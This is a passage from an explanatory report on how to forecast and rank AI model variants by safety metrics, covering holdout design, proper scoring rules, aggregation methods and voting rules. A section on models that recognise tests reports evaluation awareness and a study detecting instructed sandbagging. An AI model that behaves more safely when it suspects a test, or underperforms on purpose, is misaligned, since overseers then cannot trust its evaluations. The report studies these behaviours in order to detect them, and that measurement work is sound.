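Forecasters who predict results for whole models face the same problem, because developers release models in families that share training data, methods and often weights. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 36 were Qwen models from Alibaba. If the correlation between any two Qwen models' scores were 0.6 (an invented figure), testing all 36 would provide as much information about models in general as testing 1.6 unrelated models.

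The usual check on a forecaster is to hold out some models at random, build forecasts from the rest and score those forecasts on the held-out models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested their shortened benchmarks this way, using 75% of the models for calibration and 25% for testing. If they used all 192 models, a held-out Qwen model would have about 26 relatives in the calibration set. Some relatives are very close. Of the 41 pairs of models that a 40-item test could not separate, 24 were snapshots or size variants from the same vendor. In a separate check, two entries in the catalogue of hosted models seemed to be the same model under different names, and a random split could put one in each set.

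Random holdout makes any forecaster who predicts a model's score from its relatives look more accurate than she is. Suppose 60% of the variance in scores comes from differences between families. With 26 relatives to average, her expected squared error is about 42% of the total variance, and random holdout would measure only this error. For the first model from a new developer, she has no relatives to use, and her error is about 100%.

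*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) compares random and grouped holdout on the same data, using detectors that give no answer when their confidence is low. Each detector's threshold came with a guarantee that the error rate would exceed a set limit in at most 10% of trials. In a simulation with six groups of cases, the two best methods exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials when random splits mixed the groups. When Zhou and Wang set the threshold on three groups and tested it on the other three, the same methods exceeded the limit in 9–30% of trials.

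The pattern also appeared, less consistently, in real detectors of faulty machines and AI-generated images. The image failures came from identifiable groups. One method never exceeded a 20% error limit when the test set contained at most one of the three hardest image generators, and always did when it contained all three. Zhou and Wang could largely restore the guarantee by calculating a threshold for each group and using the strictest. In the simulation, at a 10% error limit, this reduced the share of cases one method would answer from 62% to 2%. These experiments show how a correct method can fail when a split ignores groups, though they don't involve safety benchmarks.

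There are two better ways to hold models out:

| Holdout | Forecasts are for | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| By family | The first model from an unfamiliar developer | Changes over time, if old and new models appear on both sides |
| By release date | The next models to come out | A new developer, if older relatives remain in the data |

A developer choosing among checkpoints of her own model will usually have results from earlier checkpoints, so holding out the entire family would be too strict. She should build the forecasts from earlier checkpoints and score them on later ones. Random holdout would let her use a later checkpoint to predict an earlier one, which is never possible in practice. However, each cutoff date tests only one stretch of history, and the next change in training methods may differ from past ones.

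Resampling by family, known as a cluster bootstrap, estimates the uncertainty in an average over models. Desai and colleagues had 53 models from 31 families. For a dataset like theirs, the bootstrap repeatedly draws 31 families with replacement, keeps all the models in each, and recalculates the average. The spread of these averages gives a confidence interval that allows for similarities within families, but not for kinds of model absent from all 31. A hierarchical statistical model with a level for families has the same limit, though its forecasts can be less certain for a new family than for a known one.

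### Cases chosen by their outcome

Benchmark designers may keep the prompts on which earlier models failed, since prompts that every model passes don't help to compare models. The kept prompts are not exchangeable with the discarded ones. Suppose an old agent and a new variant each fail half the time on a fifth of tasks and never on the rest, and which tasks are hard for one is independent of which are hard for the other. Both fail 10% of the time overall. A designer runs the old agent once and keeps the tasks it failed. On a second run, the old agent fails 50% of these tasks and the new variant 10%, so the new variant looks five times as safe.

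Scores for forecasts of new results on these tasks remain proper, because a forecaster can know how the designer selected the tasks and adjust her probabilities. The problem is worse when someone selects cases by the forecasted outcomes, as a developer does when she reviews her forecasters only after an incident.

In the two-metric example, suppose an evaluator scores forecasts of "both failures" only on the runs in which both occurred. A forecaster who said a double failure was certain gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while one who honestly said 5% gets 0.9025. Forecasters therefore do best by predicting a certain double failure on every run.

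*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem in public life. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The Supreme Court later acquitted the scientists. Economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 became known for their superior foresight, although anyone who keeps predicting a crisis will eventually be right.

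The researchers then simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part. The unconditional forecaster issued the same correct overall distribution every time. The extremist took the perfect forecast and added 2.5, which is two and a half standard deviations of the outcome. The table gives their average scores, where lower is better:

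| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist gets the best score when only the largest outcomes are scored, even though the CRPS is a proper scoring rule. This happens when outcomes are hard to predict. When there is little noise, the perfect forecaster gets the best score on the largest outcomes too.

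Giving severe outcomes extra weight, instead of dropping the others, causes a milder form of the problem. If the true probability of each outcome y is q(y), and someone multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y), the forecast with the lowest expected score is

w(y)q(y) / Σ w(z)q(z),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes z. Suppose a developer multiplies the score by 10 whenever both failures occur. A forecaster who believes that this happens in 5% of runs should then announce 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or 34%.

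### Scores that stress severe outcomes and stay proper

The threshold-weighted CRPS in the table avoids this problem by putting the weight on thresholds instead of outcomes:

∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Like the ordinary CRPS, this adds up Brier scores over thresholds, and it stays proper because the weight on each threshold does not depend on the outcome. A developer who cares only about harm above severity 5 sets w to 1 above 5 and to 0 below. This is equivalent to raising every severity below 5 to 5, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then using the ordinary CRPS. A forecast that puts half its probability on severity 2 and half on severity 6 scores 0.25 if the outcome is 3 and 3.25 if it is 9. All runs count, including harmless ones, so a forecaster who always predicts disaster is penalized for false alarms.

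Allen and colleagues extend this to outcome vectors by transforming the vectors before applying the energy or variogram score. For example, the developer can keep every vector with two severe harms unchanged and replace all others with zeros. If the metrics are yes/no and only double failures matter, the energy score is then 1.41 times the Brier score for "both failures". The choice of weights determines the transformation for a single metric, but many transformations are possible for several metrics, so the developer has to decide which differences between harmful outcomes should count.

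A second approach scores only the severe cases and rescales the forecast to the forecaster's distribution given that a severe outcome has occurred, which removes the incentive to exaggerate. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, points out that the score then ignores how likely she thought a severe outcome was. Suppose "severe" means at least one failure, and forecast A gives the three kinds of failure 5% each while another forecast gives them 0.5% each. A predicts failures in 15% of runs and the other in only 1.5%, but they get the same score because both treat the three kinds as equally likely once a failure has occurred. Adding a Brier score for whether a severe outcome occurs corrects this. The rescaled forecast is also undefined if the forecaster gave severe outcomes zero probability, so Allen recommends the method only for events that aren't rare, or with weights that are positive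 everywhere.

Weighted scores don't make rare failures easier to study. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests based on them generally had no more power to detect a wrong forecast than tests based on ordinary scores, and at the most extreme thresholds they had much less power than the ordinary logarithmic score. But differences in weighted scores are easier to interpret because they concern the outcomes the developer cares about. The developer can also safely group cases by anything known before the outcome, such as the type of prompt or the forecast itself. For example, it is fair to check a forecaster on all runs where it announced a risk above 20%, but not on all runs that went wrong.

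### From the benchmark to real use

Even when a benchmark uses a random sample of unrelated prompts and scores every outcome, its results may be a poor guide to performance in real use. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites a study by Bean and colleagues in which language models achieved 95% in evaluation and 34% in deployment. The paper separates the assumption that the benchmark's tasks represent the conditions of use from the assumption that its grading criterion tracks the real-world result. Either can fail, and a small set of data from real use can show which one has, without another full benchmark.

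If only the mix of prompts differs, the developer can use likelihood-ratio weighting. She multiplies the score on each prompt by

probability of the prompt in real use / probability of the prompt in the test.

This weight depends only on the prompt, not on the outcome, so the score stays proper. The weighted average has the right expected value if the model behaves the same way on a given prompt in the benchmark and in real use, but it can be much less precise. Suppose tricky tasks make up 2% of a benchmark and 20% of real use. The weights are 10 for tricky tasks and 0.82 for the others, and by a standard approximation 1,000 weighted runs give about the same precision as 377 unweighted ones. If the benchmark contains no tricky tasks at all, weighting can't make up for their absence. The developer also has to estimate how likely each prompt is in real use, which is especially hard for long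 conversations, where each user message depends on the model's previous answer.

Corrections for a judge's errors depend on a similar assumption. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that some corrections fail when the labelled examples have a different mix from the test. Suppose a judge misclassifies 5% of harmful responses and 5% of safe ones. If half the labelled examples are harmful, 95% of the responses it flags are harmful. In a test where only 1% are harmful, that share falls to 16%, although the judge's error rates haven't changed. A correction therefore still works if it uses the two error rates instead of carrying over the 95%.

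If a benchmark was in a model's training data, the model may have memorised the answers or, for a safety benchmark, learned to refuse those particular requests. This contamination makes public prompts different from new ones. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) found signs of contamination in many models, but to different degrees, so two models with similar scores may not deserve the same confidence. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) recommends withheld questions with varied wording, because some models do worse when the wording changes.

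Private prompts can be used to measure the difference. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) describes a planning contest among 20 teams in which average scores were 11.3 points lower on private cases than on public ones, although the two rankings were correlated. The public cases might have been adequate for ranking the entries, but success probabilities based on them would have been about 11 points too high for the private cases. Private test prompts are exchangeable with new prompts if the same people write both in the same way. They can still differ from real requests, and they lose their value once they leak into training data.

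The model can also change between the test and real use. A provider may route requests to different hardware, compress the model to save money or replace it without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose comparing the model's current answers to a fixed set of prompts with stored answers from the original. They tried this with 16 hosted models and 500 prompts and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The check has to allow for a model giving different answers to the same prompt. It can show that a model still behaves as it did on those prompts, but not that its weights are unchanged.

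### Models that recognise a test

The hardest difference to correct arises when a model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Developers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It matters for forecasts because the same prompt may then have different failure rates in tests and in real use, and no weighting of prompts can adjust for that.

In recent system cards, the safety reports published with their models, developers describe evaluation awareness as a growing concern. Anthropic saw "concerning hints" of it in Claude Opus 4.8, with apparently modest effects on behaviour. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voices such awareness significantly more often than earlier models. It also reports significant rates of awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which does not always voice it. The September 9 update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence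 of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be considered alongside the evaluation awareness findings. According to the trade news site Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

Much of this awareness doesn't appear in a model's output. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's findings for Claude Mythos Preview, where measurements of internal activity suggested unstated awareness that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. Of the individual turns in those conversations, 7.6% showed clear awareness and another 9.4% were ambiguous, but the output expressed awareness in only 1.1%. These rates and Astra's 41.1% come from different tests and methods, so they don't show which model is more aware.

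Awareness of being tested also doesn't prove that a model behaves differently. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment on this question. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful system prompts and misuse, while other results changed little. Anthropic concluded that the model might take part in harmful misuse more often in real use than its tests suggested. But it also offered another explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the model would be just as cautious with real users.

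If behaviour does change, the ranking of variants can change too. Suppose two variants fail in 15% of runs when they don't suspect a test and never fail when they do. One suspects a test in 10% of runs and the other in 40%. Their measured failure rates are 13.5% and 9%, so the second looks a third safer, although both would fail equally often with users who don't make them suspect a test. A forecaster who predicted 9% for the second variant would score well in testing but be badly miscalibrated after release.

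Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether statistics can detect such changes. They studied sandbagging, which in their experiment meant that a model behaved more cautiously in a test than it normally would. They instructed models to do this on either all 196 HarmBench prompts (uniform) or only some of them (selective). Their main statistic, person-fit, measures how unusual a model's pattern of results is for its ability. A model that passes difficult items and fails easy ones gets a poor fit even if its total score is ordinary. They set the cutoff so that 10% of genuine models would trigger a false alarm.

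| Kind of sandbagging | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Selective | 80–100%, depending on the instructions |
| Uniform | 35% overall |

Uniform sandbagging is hard to detect because a model that is cautious on every prompt looks like a genuinely cautious model. Its test results can be exchangeable with each other but not with its behaviour in real use, so comparing test runs with each other isn't enough. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had more success using a record of the model's earlier behaviour. A 40-item check for a shift in ability flagged 84% of uniform runs, and the two methods together caught 94–97% of both kinds of sandbagging. A developer has such a record for an established model but may not have one for a new variant. A variant can also become more cautious because its safety training worked.

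False alarms also limit the method. If one model in 100 sandbags selectively and person-fit detects 90% of those, only about 8% of the models it flags are sandbagging. The models in the experiment were following instructions, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that such models may be easier to detect than ones that vary their answers more adversarially. They also note that they haven't shown their methods would detect a model trained to evade them.

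## From a joint forecast to a choice of variant

To rank the variants, the developer needs a loss function as well as a joint forecast, even if the forecast scored well on held-out models and passed every calibration check. For each variant, she multiplies the loss from each combination of failures by the forecast probability of that combination, then adds up the results. The variant with the lowest total, or expected loss, ranks first.

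### When dependence changes the choice

Sometimes the separate failure rates are enough. Anthropic's refusal figures, for example, left Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unranked. Harmful and harmless requests are different prompts, so no single response can fail both tests, and the loss is a sum of two separate costs. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. Fable 5.1 then has the lowest expected loss if a harmful response is less than about 4 times as bad as refusing a harmless request. Fable 5 has the lowest if it is between about 4 and 130 times as bad, and Mythos 5 if it is worse than that. (The upper boundary is very rough, because it depends on a difference of 0.02 percentage points in over-refusal.)

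Dependence between failures can matter when one run can fail in several ways. Variant 1 below is the agent from the two-metric example, which fails each metric in 10% of runs and both in 5%. Variant 2 fails each metric in 9% of runs, and its failures on the two metrics are independent.

| What the developer counts | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Better variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per run | 0.20 | 0.18 | 2 |
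| Runs with both failures | 5% | 0.8% | 2 |
| Runs with any failure | 15% | 17.2% | 1 |

Variant 2 is better on each metric separately, but variant 1 has more runs in which nothing goes wrong, because its failures tend to fall in the same runs. If a single failure costs 1 and a double failure costs c, the expected loss is

p₁ + p₂ + (c − 2)p₁₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and p₁₂ is the share of runs with both failures. When c is 2, the loss is a sum over metrics, the last term disappears, and dependence is irrelevant. The same holds for any number of metrics as long as the loss adds up a separate cost for each. For any other c, the developer needs p₁₂. Variant 1 is the better choice if a double failure is less than about 1.5 times as bad as a single one, and variant 2 is better otherwise.

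A forecaster who assumed independence would wrongly predict at least one failure in 19% of variant 1's runs and prefer variant 2 for every value of c.

The developer can check in advance whether she needs to know the dependence. The share of runs with any failure is at least the larger of the two failure rates and at most their sum. That range is 10–20% for variant 1 and 9–18% for variant 2, so she can't rank them from the separate rates alone. A third variant that failed each metric 4% of the time would have failures in at most 8% of runs, so it would beat both of the others whatever the dependence between its failures.

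Even when the choice between "any" and "both" changes the numbers a great deal, it may not change the ranking. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean benchmark for models that handle images and text, used two judge models. On one part of the benchmark, attacks succeeded 30.9% of the time on average if a flag from either judge counted, and 13.8% if both had to agree. The most and least vulnerable of the 12 tested models were the same either way. (These were two verdicts on one kind of failure, so the example is only an analogy.)

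### The procedure

The whole procedure has seven steps. It is a proposal, since no published study appears to have carried it out from start to finish.

1. Choose the unit of evaluation, such as one run, and write down the loss before looking at any results.
2. Define the outcome vector, and grade every metric on the same run.
3. Fit several rival forecasters, with independence as the baseline.
4. Score them on model families or later checkpoints that they haven't seen, using a strictly proper rule.
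5. Check the calibration of the best one, starting with the number of failures per run.
6. Compute each variant's expected loss, with an interval for its uncertainty.
7. Rank two variants only if their intervals don't overlap.

The baseline in step 3 multiplies the separate failure rates. A second forecaster can use a copula, which adds a model of dependence to those rates. The normal copula, for example, gives each metric a hidden score that follows a bell curve and counts a failure when the score passes a threshold. A correlation of about 0.74 between the two hidden scores reproduces variant 1's 5% double-failure rate.

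With more metrics, the choice of copula becomes a substantive assumption. In the earlier example of three metrics, the individual and pairwise failure rates allowed triple failures in 0% to 5% of runs. The normal copula predicts 3.4%, but the pairwise data don't support that figure over any other in that range.

A third forecaster can use a multidimensional item response model. It replaces the single ability in the ordinary model with several, and sets the probability of a safe response at

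1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − d))).

Metrics that rely on the same ability θ then tend to fail together. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to individual benchmark items, alongside their factor analysis. The abilities in their model vary between AI models, but to forecast how often one variant's failures coincide, the developer would need a quantity that varies between tasks, such as how tricky the task is. The second and third forecasters may also be nearly the same. If the item response model uses a cumulative normal curve instead of a logistic one, a version with one ability gives exactly the joint probabilities of a normal copula with one common factor.

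In step 4, a good overall score doesn't guarantee a good choice of variant. Forecast B, which treats variant 1's failures as independent, has an expected energy score only 1.2% worse than the true forecast's, but it leads the developer to choose the wrong variant if her loss counts runs with at least one failure. She should therefore also compute a Brier score for the event that determines her loss, here "at least one failure".

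The last two steps often end without a ranking. After 1,000 independent runs of each variant, the 95% intervals for "any failure" would overlap, at about 13–17% for variant 1 and 15–20% for variant 2, so the developer shouldn't rank the variants on this evidence. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, she would need about 4,400 runs of each. She would need about 8,300 to detect the difference in the average number of failures, but only about 250 for the share of double failures, because the variants differ much more on that measure. All these run counts rise if the runs come in clusters.

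Checking whether intervals overlap is a cautious way to compare two variants. If their estimates are equally precise, the 95% intervals separate only when the estimates differ by about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, whereas an ordinary test requires 1.96. An interval for the difference is more sensitive, especially if both variants attempted the same tasks. Some caution is still useful when there are many variants, because ten variants form 45 pairs, and a few could look different at the 5% level by chance alone.

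### Averages and double counting

Most leaderboards average the scores without making a forecast. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) ranks 14 models by their mean safety score on 2,680 prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tie at 1.00, but because scores are rounded, each could have failed up to 13 prompts completely. Lower in the ranking, the order depends on which languages are included. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the English prompts (0.65 to 0.63) but lower across all four languages (0.53 to 0.60).

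A weighted average corresponds to a loss that adds up a separate cost for each metric, so it ignores whether failures coincide. Correlation across models causes a different problem, because two benchmarks that measure the same behaviour give that behaviour twice the weight. Suppose two variants get these scores, where higher is better and the first two benchmarks are near-duplicates:

| | Refusal test 1 | Refusal test 2 | Answering harmless requests | Plain average | Average after merging the refusal tests |
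|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First variant | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Second variant | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The first variant has the higher plain average, but the second scores higher if the two refusal tests count as one. Neither weighting is automatically right. The first variant is the better choice if refusing harmful requests should carry more than 62.5% of the total weight. The plain average gives refusal 67%, but only because two of the tests happen to measure it.

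Fonseca Rivera and colleagues raise the same objection to averaging their eight benchmarks. Five test refusal of harmful requests and one tests over-refusal, so a model that gained 4 points on each of the five could lose almost 20 points on over-refusal and still raise its average. They recommend that evaluators report distinct abilities separately and justify the weights in any combined score.

Some leaderboards limit the problem by averaging in stages. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that both read and produce images, averages within subcategories of harm, then within categories, then across categories, so a category with many subcategories counts no more than one with few. This helps only if near-duplicates are in the same category.

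*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) offers a more systematic solution. The benchmark's designer chooses a measure of distance between tasks, and a formula makes tasks that are close together share their weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that the weights can jump suddenly if a group of near-copies must always have the same total weight as a single task. For example, a benchmark might contain one task on its own and three near-copies of another. If the three are equally similar to each other, they share half the weight and get 1/6 each. If two of them are slightly closer to each other than to the third, those two get 1/8 each and the third gets 1/4. A tiny change in the tasks can therefore move the third task's weight from 1/6 to 1/4. To avoid such jumps, they use a weaker rule, under which adding a near-copy changes the weights only of tasks near it.

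The designer still has to choose the distance. Correlation across models is an obvious candidate, but Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks often correlate because they share a format. Weights based on correlation could therefore merge two benchmarks that test different behaviours in the same format. The evidence that such weights help is also limited. *OutSafe-Bench* (2025), a test of offensive content in several media, reports a correlation with human labels of 0.57 for a score that accounts for correlations between risks, and 0.52 for an equal-weight average.

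The formula for combining scores can matter as much as the weights. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, compare three ways to combine a model's safety score x with its capability score y. Take one model with scores of 0.95 and 0.55 and another with 0.72 on both:

| Formula | Unbalanced model | Balanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average, (x + y)/2 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Root mean square, √((x² + y²)/2) | 0.78 | 0.72 |
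| Closeness to a perfect score, 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²)/2) | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The leaderboard's designers chose the last formula because they want to reward balance. This preference is a value judgement, and a developer who thought safety mattered more than capability would have reason to reject it. All three formulas give the same result if x and y are swapped, so each rates a very safe but weak model as highly as a very capable but unsafe one.

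### Comparing whole distributions

Averages also hide how results vary from one response to the next. Stochastic dominance, an idea from economics, compares entire distributions. One model has first-order dominance over another if, for every possible score, it is at least as likely to exceed that score. Anyone who prefers higher scores should then choose it, whatever their loss function. Second-order dominance requires only that the average of the model's worst 1% of results is at least as good as the other's, and likewise for the worst 2%, 3% and so on up to 100%. Any risk-averse person should then prefer the dominant model. For example, a variant that always causes harm of 1 has second-order but not first-order dominance over one that causes harm of 0 or 2 with equal chance.

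In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) apply second-order dominance to several metrics at once. They convert each of a response's scores into a percentile among all the models' responses, then take a weighted geometric mean of the percentiles to get one number per response, called a metrics portfolio. Strict dominance is rare in real data, so for each pair of models they compute a violation ratio, which is 0 if the first model dominates the second and 1 if the second dominates the first. The model with the lowest average ratio against the others ranks first.

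They compared this ranking with mean win rate, a common leaderboard method that counts how often a model beats the others but not by how much. On 5,000 instructions, Flan-T5 ranked sixth of 12 models by mean win rate but close to last by every other method they tried. They also ranked five models by six toxicity metrics, on about 200,000 completions per model. MPT 30B came first and Llama 2 70B last. Here, too, the choice of what to grade affected the ranking. Falcon 40B was fourth when the toxicity scorer scored only the model's completion, and second when it scored the prompt and completion together.

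Nitsure and colleagues note that the geometric mean ignores correlations between metrics. Coincident failures do still affect the result, because a response that fails on two metrics gets an especially low number. How low depends on the percentiles, however. For variants 1 and 2, the portfolio would treat a double failure as only 1.3 times as bad as a single one. This is below the break-even point of about 1.5, and variant 1 ranks first, with a violation ratio of 0.23 against 0.77. A method designed for risk-averse choices would thus favour the variant with six times as many double failures. (It assumes continuous metrics, so yes/no results are an awkward fit.)

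Their alternative, the empirical copula, scores each response by the share of responses it beats on every metric. This accounts for correlations, and it agreed better than the geometric mean with ChatGPT's ratings of the same responses, which stood in for human judgement. But its rankings were less stable in small samples, and it took about 1.5 hours to compute on 5,000 instructions, compared with 0.87 seconds for the geometric mean.

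*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) compares models on several metrics together, without reducing each response to one number. It defines one model as dominating another if their responses can be paired so that the first model's response is at least as good on every metric in every pair. If no such pairing exists, the paper uses optimal transport, a method for finding the best match between two distributions, to find the pairing with the smallest violation.

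Under the best pairing of variants 1 and 2, variant 1 is worse in 4.2% of pairs and variant 2 in 2.2%. Neither dominates, which fits the earlier finding that the choice depends on the loss. Variant 1's violation ratio is 4.2/(4.2 + 2.2) = 0.66 and variant 2's is 0.34, so variant 2 ranks first.

When only two models are compared, however, dependence can't affect this order. The gap between 4.2% and 2.2% is exactly the gap between the variants' average numbers of failures, 0.20 and 0.18. The smoother cost that Rioux and colleagues use in their experiments has the same property. It charges log(1 + exp(βz)) when a model falls short by z on a metric, and

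log(1 + exp(βz)) − log(1 + exp(−βz)) = βz.

Swapping the two models therefore changes the total cost by β times the difference between their summed average scores, no matter how the responses are paired. The model with the higher sum always has the lower ratio. Dependence still affects the size of the ratio, so it can influence significance tests and rankings of three or more models.

Rioux and colleagues tested the method on the same 12 models with nine metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap with a reference answer. The method's ranking agreed better with ChatGPT's than the ranking from either version of the portfolio did. They suggest this is because the method captures dependence between metrics, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

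Exact optimal transport also needs a lot of data. With nine metrics, halving the estimation error can take 512 times as many responses, so Rioux and colleagues add a term that smooths the pairing and reduces this to the usual four times. To rank the models, they test each of the 132 ordered pairs, correct for the number of tests, and award points for each significant win. This correction makes the ranking more trustworthy than one based on raw averages, however much the dependence between metrics matters.

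### Union of failures and the worst cases

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, concentrate on the worst responses. Three judge models rate each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, and each rating becomes a harm intensity h between 0 and 1. The method combines the four as if they were probabilities of independent failures:

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄).

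For example, two intensities of 0.5 and two of 0 give H = 0.75. Abhishek and colleagues call the independence assumption a heuristic and don't interpret H as a real probability. Because the H values of bad responses cluster near 1, they also compute the log-risk, −log(1 − H). Their main statistic is the average log-risk of the worst 5% of responses, which is known in finance as the conditional value at risk.

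These summaries can disagree. Suppose each failure by variant 1 or 2 has an intensity of 0.9 and each pass has an intensity of 0. Variant 1 then has the lower average H (0.140 against 0.155), but variant 2 has the lower average log-risk (0.41 against 0.46). The log-risk is a sum over the four kinds of harm, so its average doesn't depend on whether they coincide. Only the average log-risk over the worst 5% of runs reflects the danger of double failures. Variant 2 does far better on it (2.7 against 4.6), because in those runs it usually fails only one metric while variant 1 always fails both.

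The researchers tested 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest worst-case log-risk, 1.7, and Llama 3.1 405B had the highest, 8.4. In the summary table, the average and the worst-case statistic rank 54 of the 55 pairs of models the same way, although the researchers argue that averages hide differences in worst-case risk. The exception is Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are close on both measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the three judges, though the judges didn't know which model they were rating. A model that refuses or deflects can score well without being useful.

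Abhishek and colleagues' use of the results is a better guide for a developer. When they resampled the prompts, many pairs of models were clearly separable but some closely ranked ones were not, so they sort the models into risk tiers instead of giving a complete ranking. They also suggest setting a maximum tolerable risk and discarding every model above it. A limit of 4, for example, would leave five of the 11 models, and the developer could then choose among those on other grounds.

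### Voting rules and Arrow's theorem

Another approach treats each metric as a voter that ranks the models. This avoids the need to put toxicity, refusal and accuracy on a common scale. With pairwise majority, one model beats another if it does better on more metrics. The trouble is that the results can go round in a circle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found this example in the formal logic section of MMLU:

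| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Shortness of answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. A search over sets of three models and three metrics found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Averaging the models' ranks removes the cycles but makes the result depend on which other models are present. On high school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 ranked fifth. After Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 ranked fourth and Claude 3 Opus fifth. Such flips occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

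The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule of this type can avoid every such problem. With at least three models and two metrics, no method that works for all possible sets of rankings can meet these conditions together:

- it always produces a coherent ranking;
- if every metric prefers one model to another, so does the overall ranking;
- the order of two models depends only on how the metrics rank those two;
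- no single metric always decides the outcome.

Real metrics don't produce every possible set of rankings, and Gordienko and colleagues identify patterns under which majority voting meets all the conditions. In a single-peaked pattern, for example, the models can be ordered along a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each metric ranks them lower the further they are on either side of its top choice. The number of metrics also has to be odd. In their main experiment, majority voting gave a coherent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. For one accuracy metric combined with two efficiency metrics, the figure was 81%. Safety metrics that conflict, such as refusal and over-refusal, may resemble this last combination, but the study didn't test any.

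When voting produces a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a model that beats every other one. If there is none, the developer takes the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, then chooses from that group by the metric that matters most to her. Of 80 OpenML datasets, 40 gave a coherent ranking, another 21 had an overall winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

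Voting ignores whether failures coincide and gives near-duplicate metrics extra votes. In the double-counting example, the first variant wins two metrics to one, but merging the refusal tests produces a tie. Voting also ignores margins, so leads of 0.01 on two metrics outweigh a deficit of 0.50 on a third.

Expected loss avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses the size of each failure and not just the order of the models. It always gives a coherent ranking, and adding a third variant can't reverse the order of the first two if the loss and the forecasts stay the same. But the developer has to state how many failures of one kind are as bad as one failure of another, which she doesn't have to do with voting. If a method rescales scores using the models being compared, adding a model can reverse the order of the others. For instance, the percentiles in Nitsure and colleagues' portfolio change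 whenever someone adds a model.

Applied to variants 1 and 2, the methods give different answers:

| Method | What it does with dependence | First place |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Ignores it | 2 |
| Metrics portfolio with second-order dominance | Penalises coincident failures, by an amount that depends on the percentiles | 1 |
| Multivariate dominance | Affects the size of the violation, but not the order of two models | 2 |
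| SHARP, average H | Counts a double failure as only slightly worse than a single one | 1 |
| SHARP, worst 5% of log-risk | Penalises coincident failures heavily | 2 |
| Majority vote | Ignores it | 2 |
| Expected loss | Depends on the loss | 1 if a double failure is less than about 1.5 times as bad as a single one, otherwise 2 |

### Is the forecast worth the trouble?

A developer who has graded every metric on the same runs often doesn't need a forecaster. She can average the loss over those runs, which estimates the expected loss directly, captures any dependence between the metrics, and requires no assumptions about copulas or abilities. Anyone with the records can check the arithmetic. For "any failure" in the example above, this means counting the runs with at least one failure.

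Simple methods are also easier to repeat. Gautam and colleagues give the example of a Norwegian public agency that must choose the safest of several models for a guidance service, under Norwegian requirements for language, policy and data handling, and rerun the evaluation when the models are updated. Such an agency is unlikely to have statisticians who can fit and defend an item response model. A plain table of failure rates and a written list of priorities would let outsiders see how the agency reached its decision and spot a bad assumption that a complicated forecast could hide.

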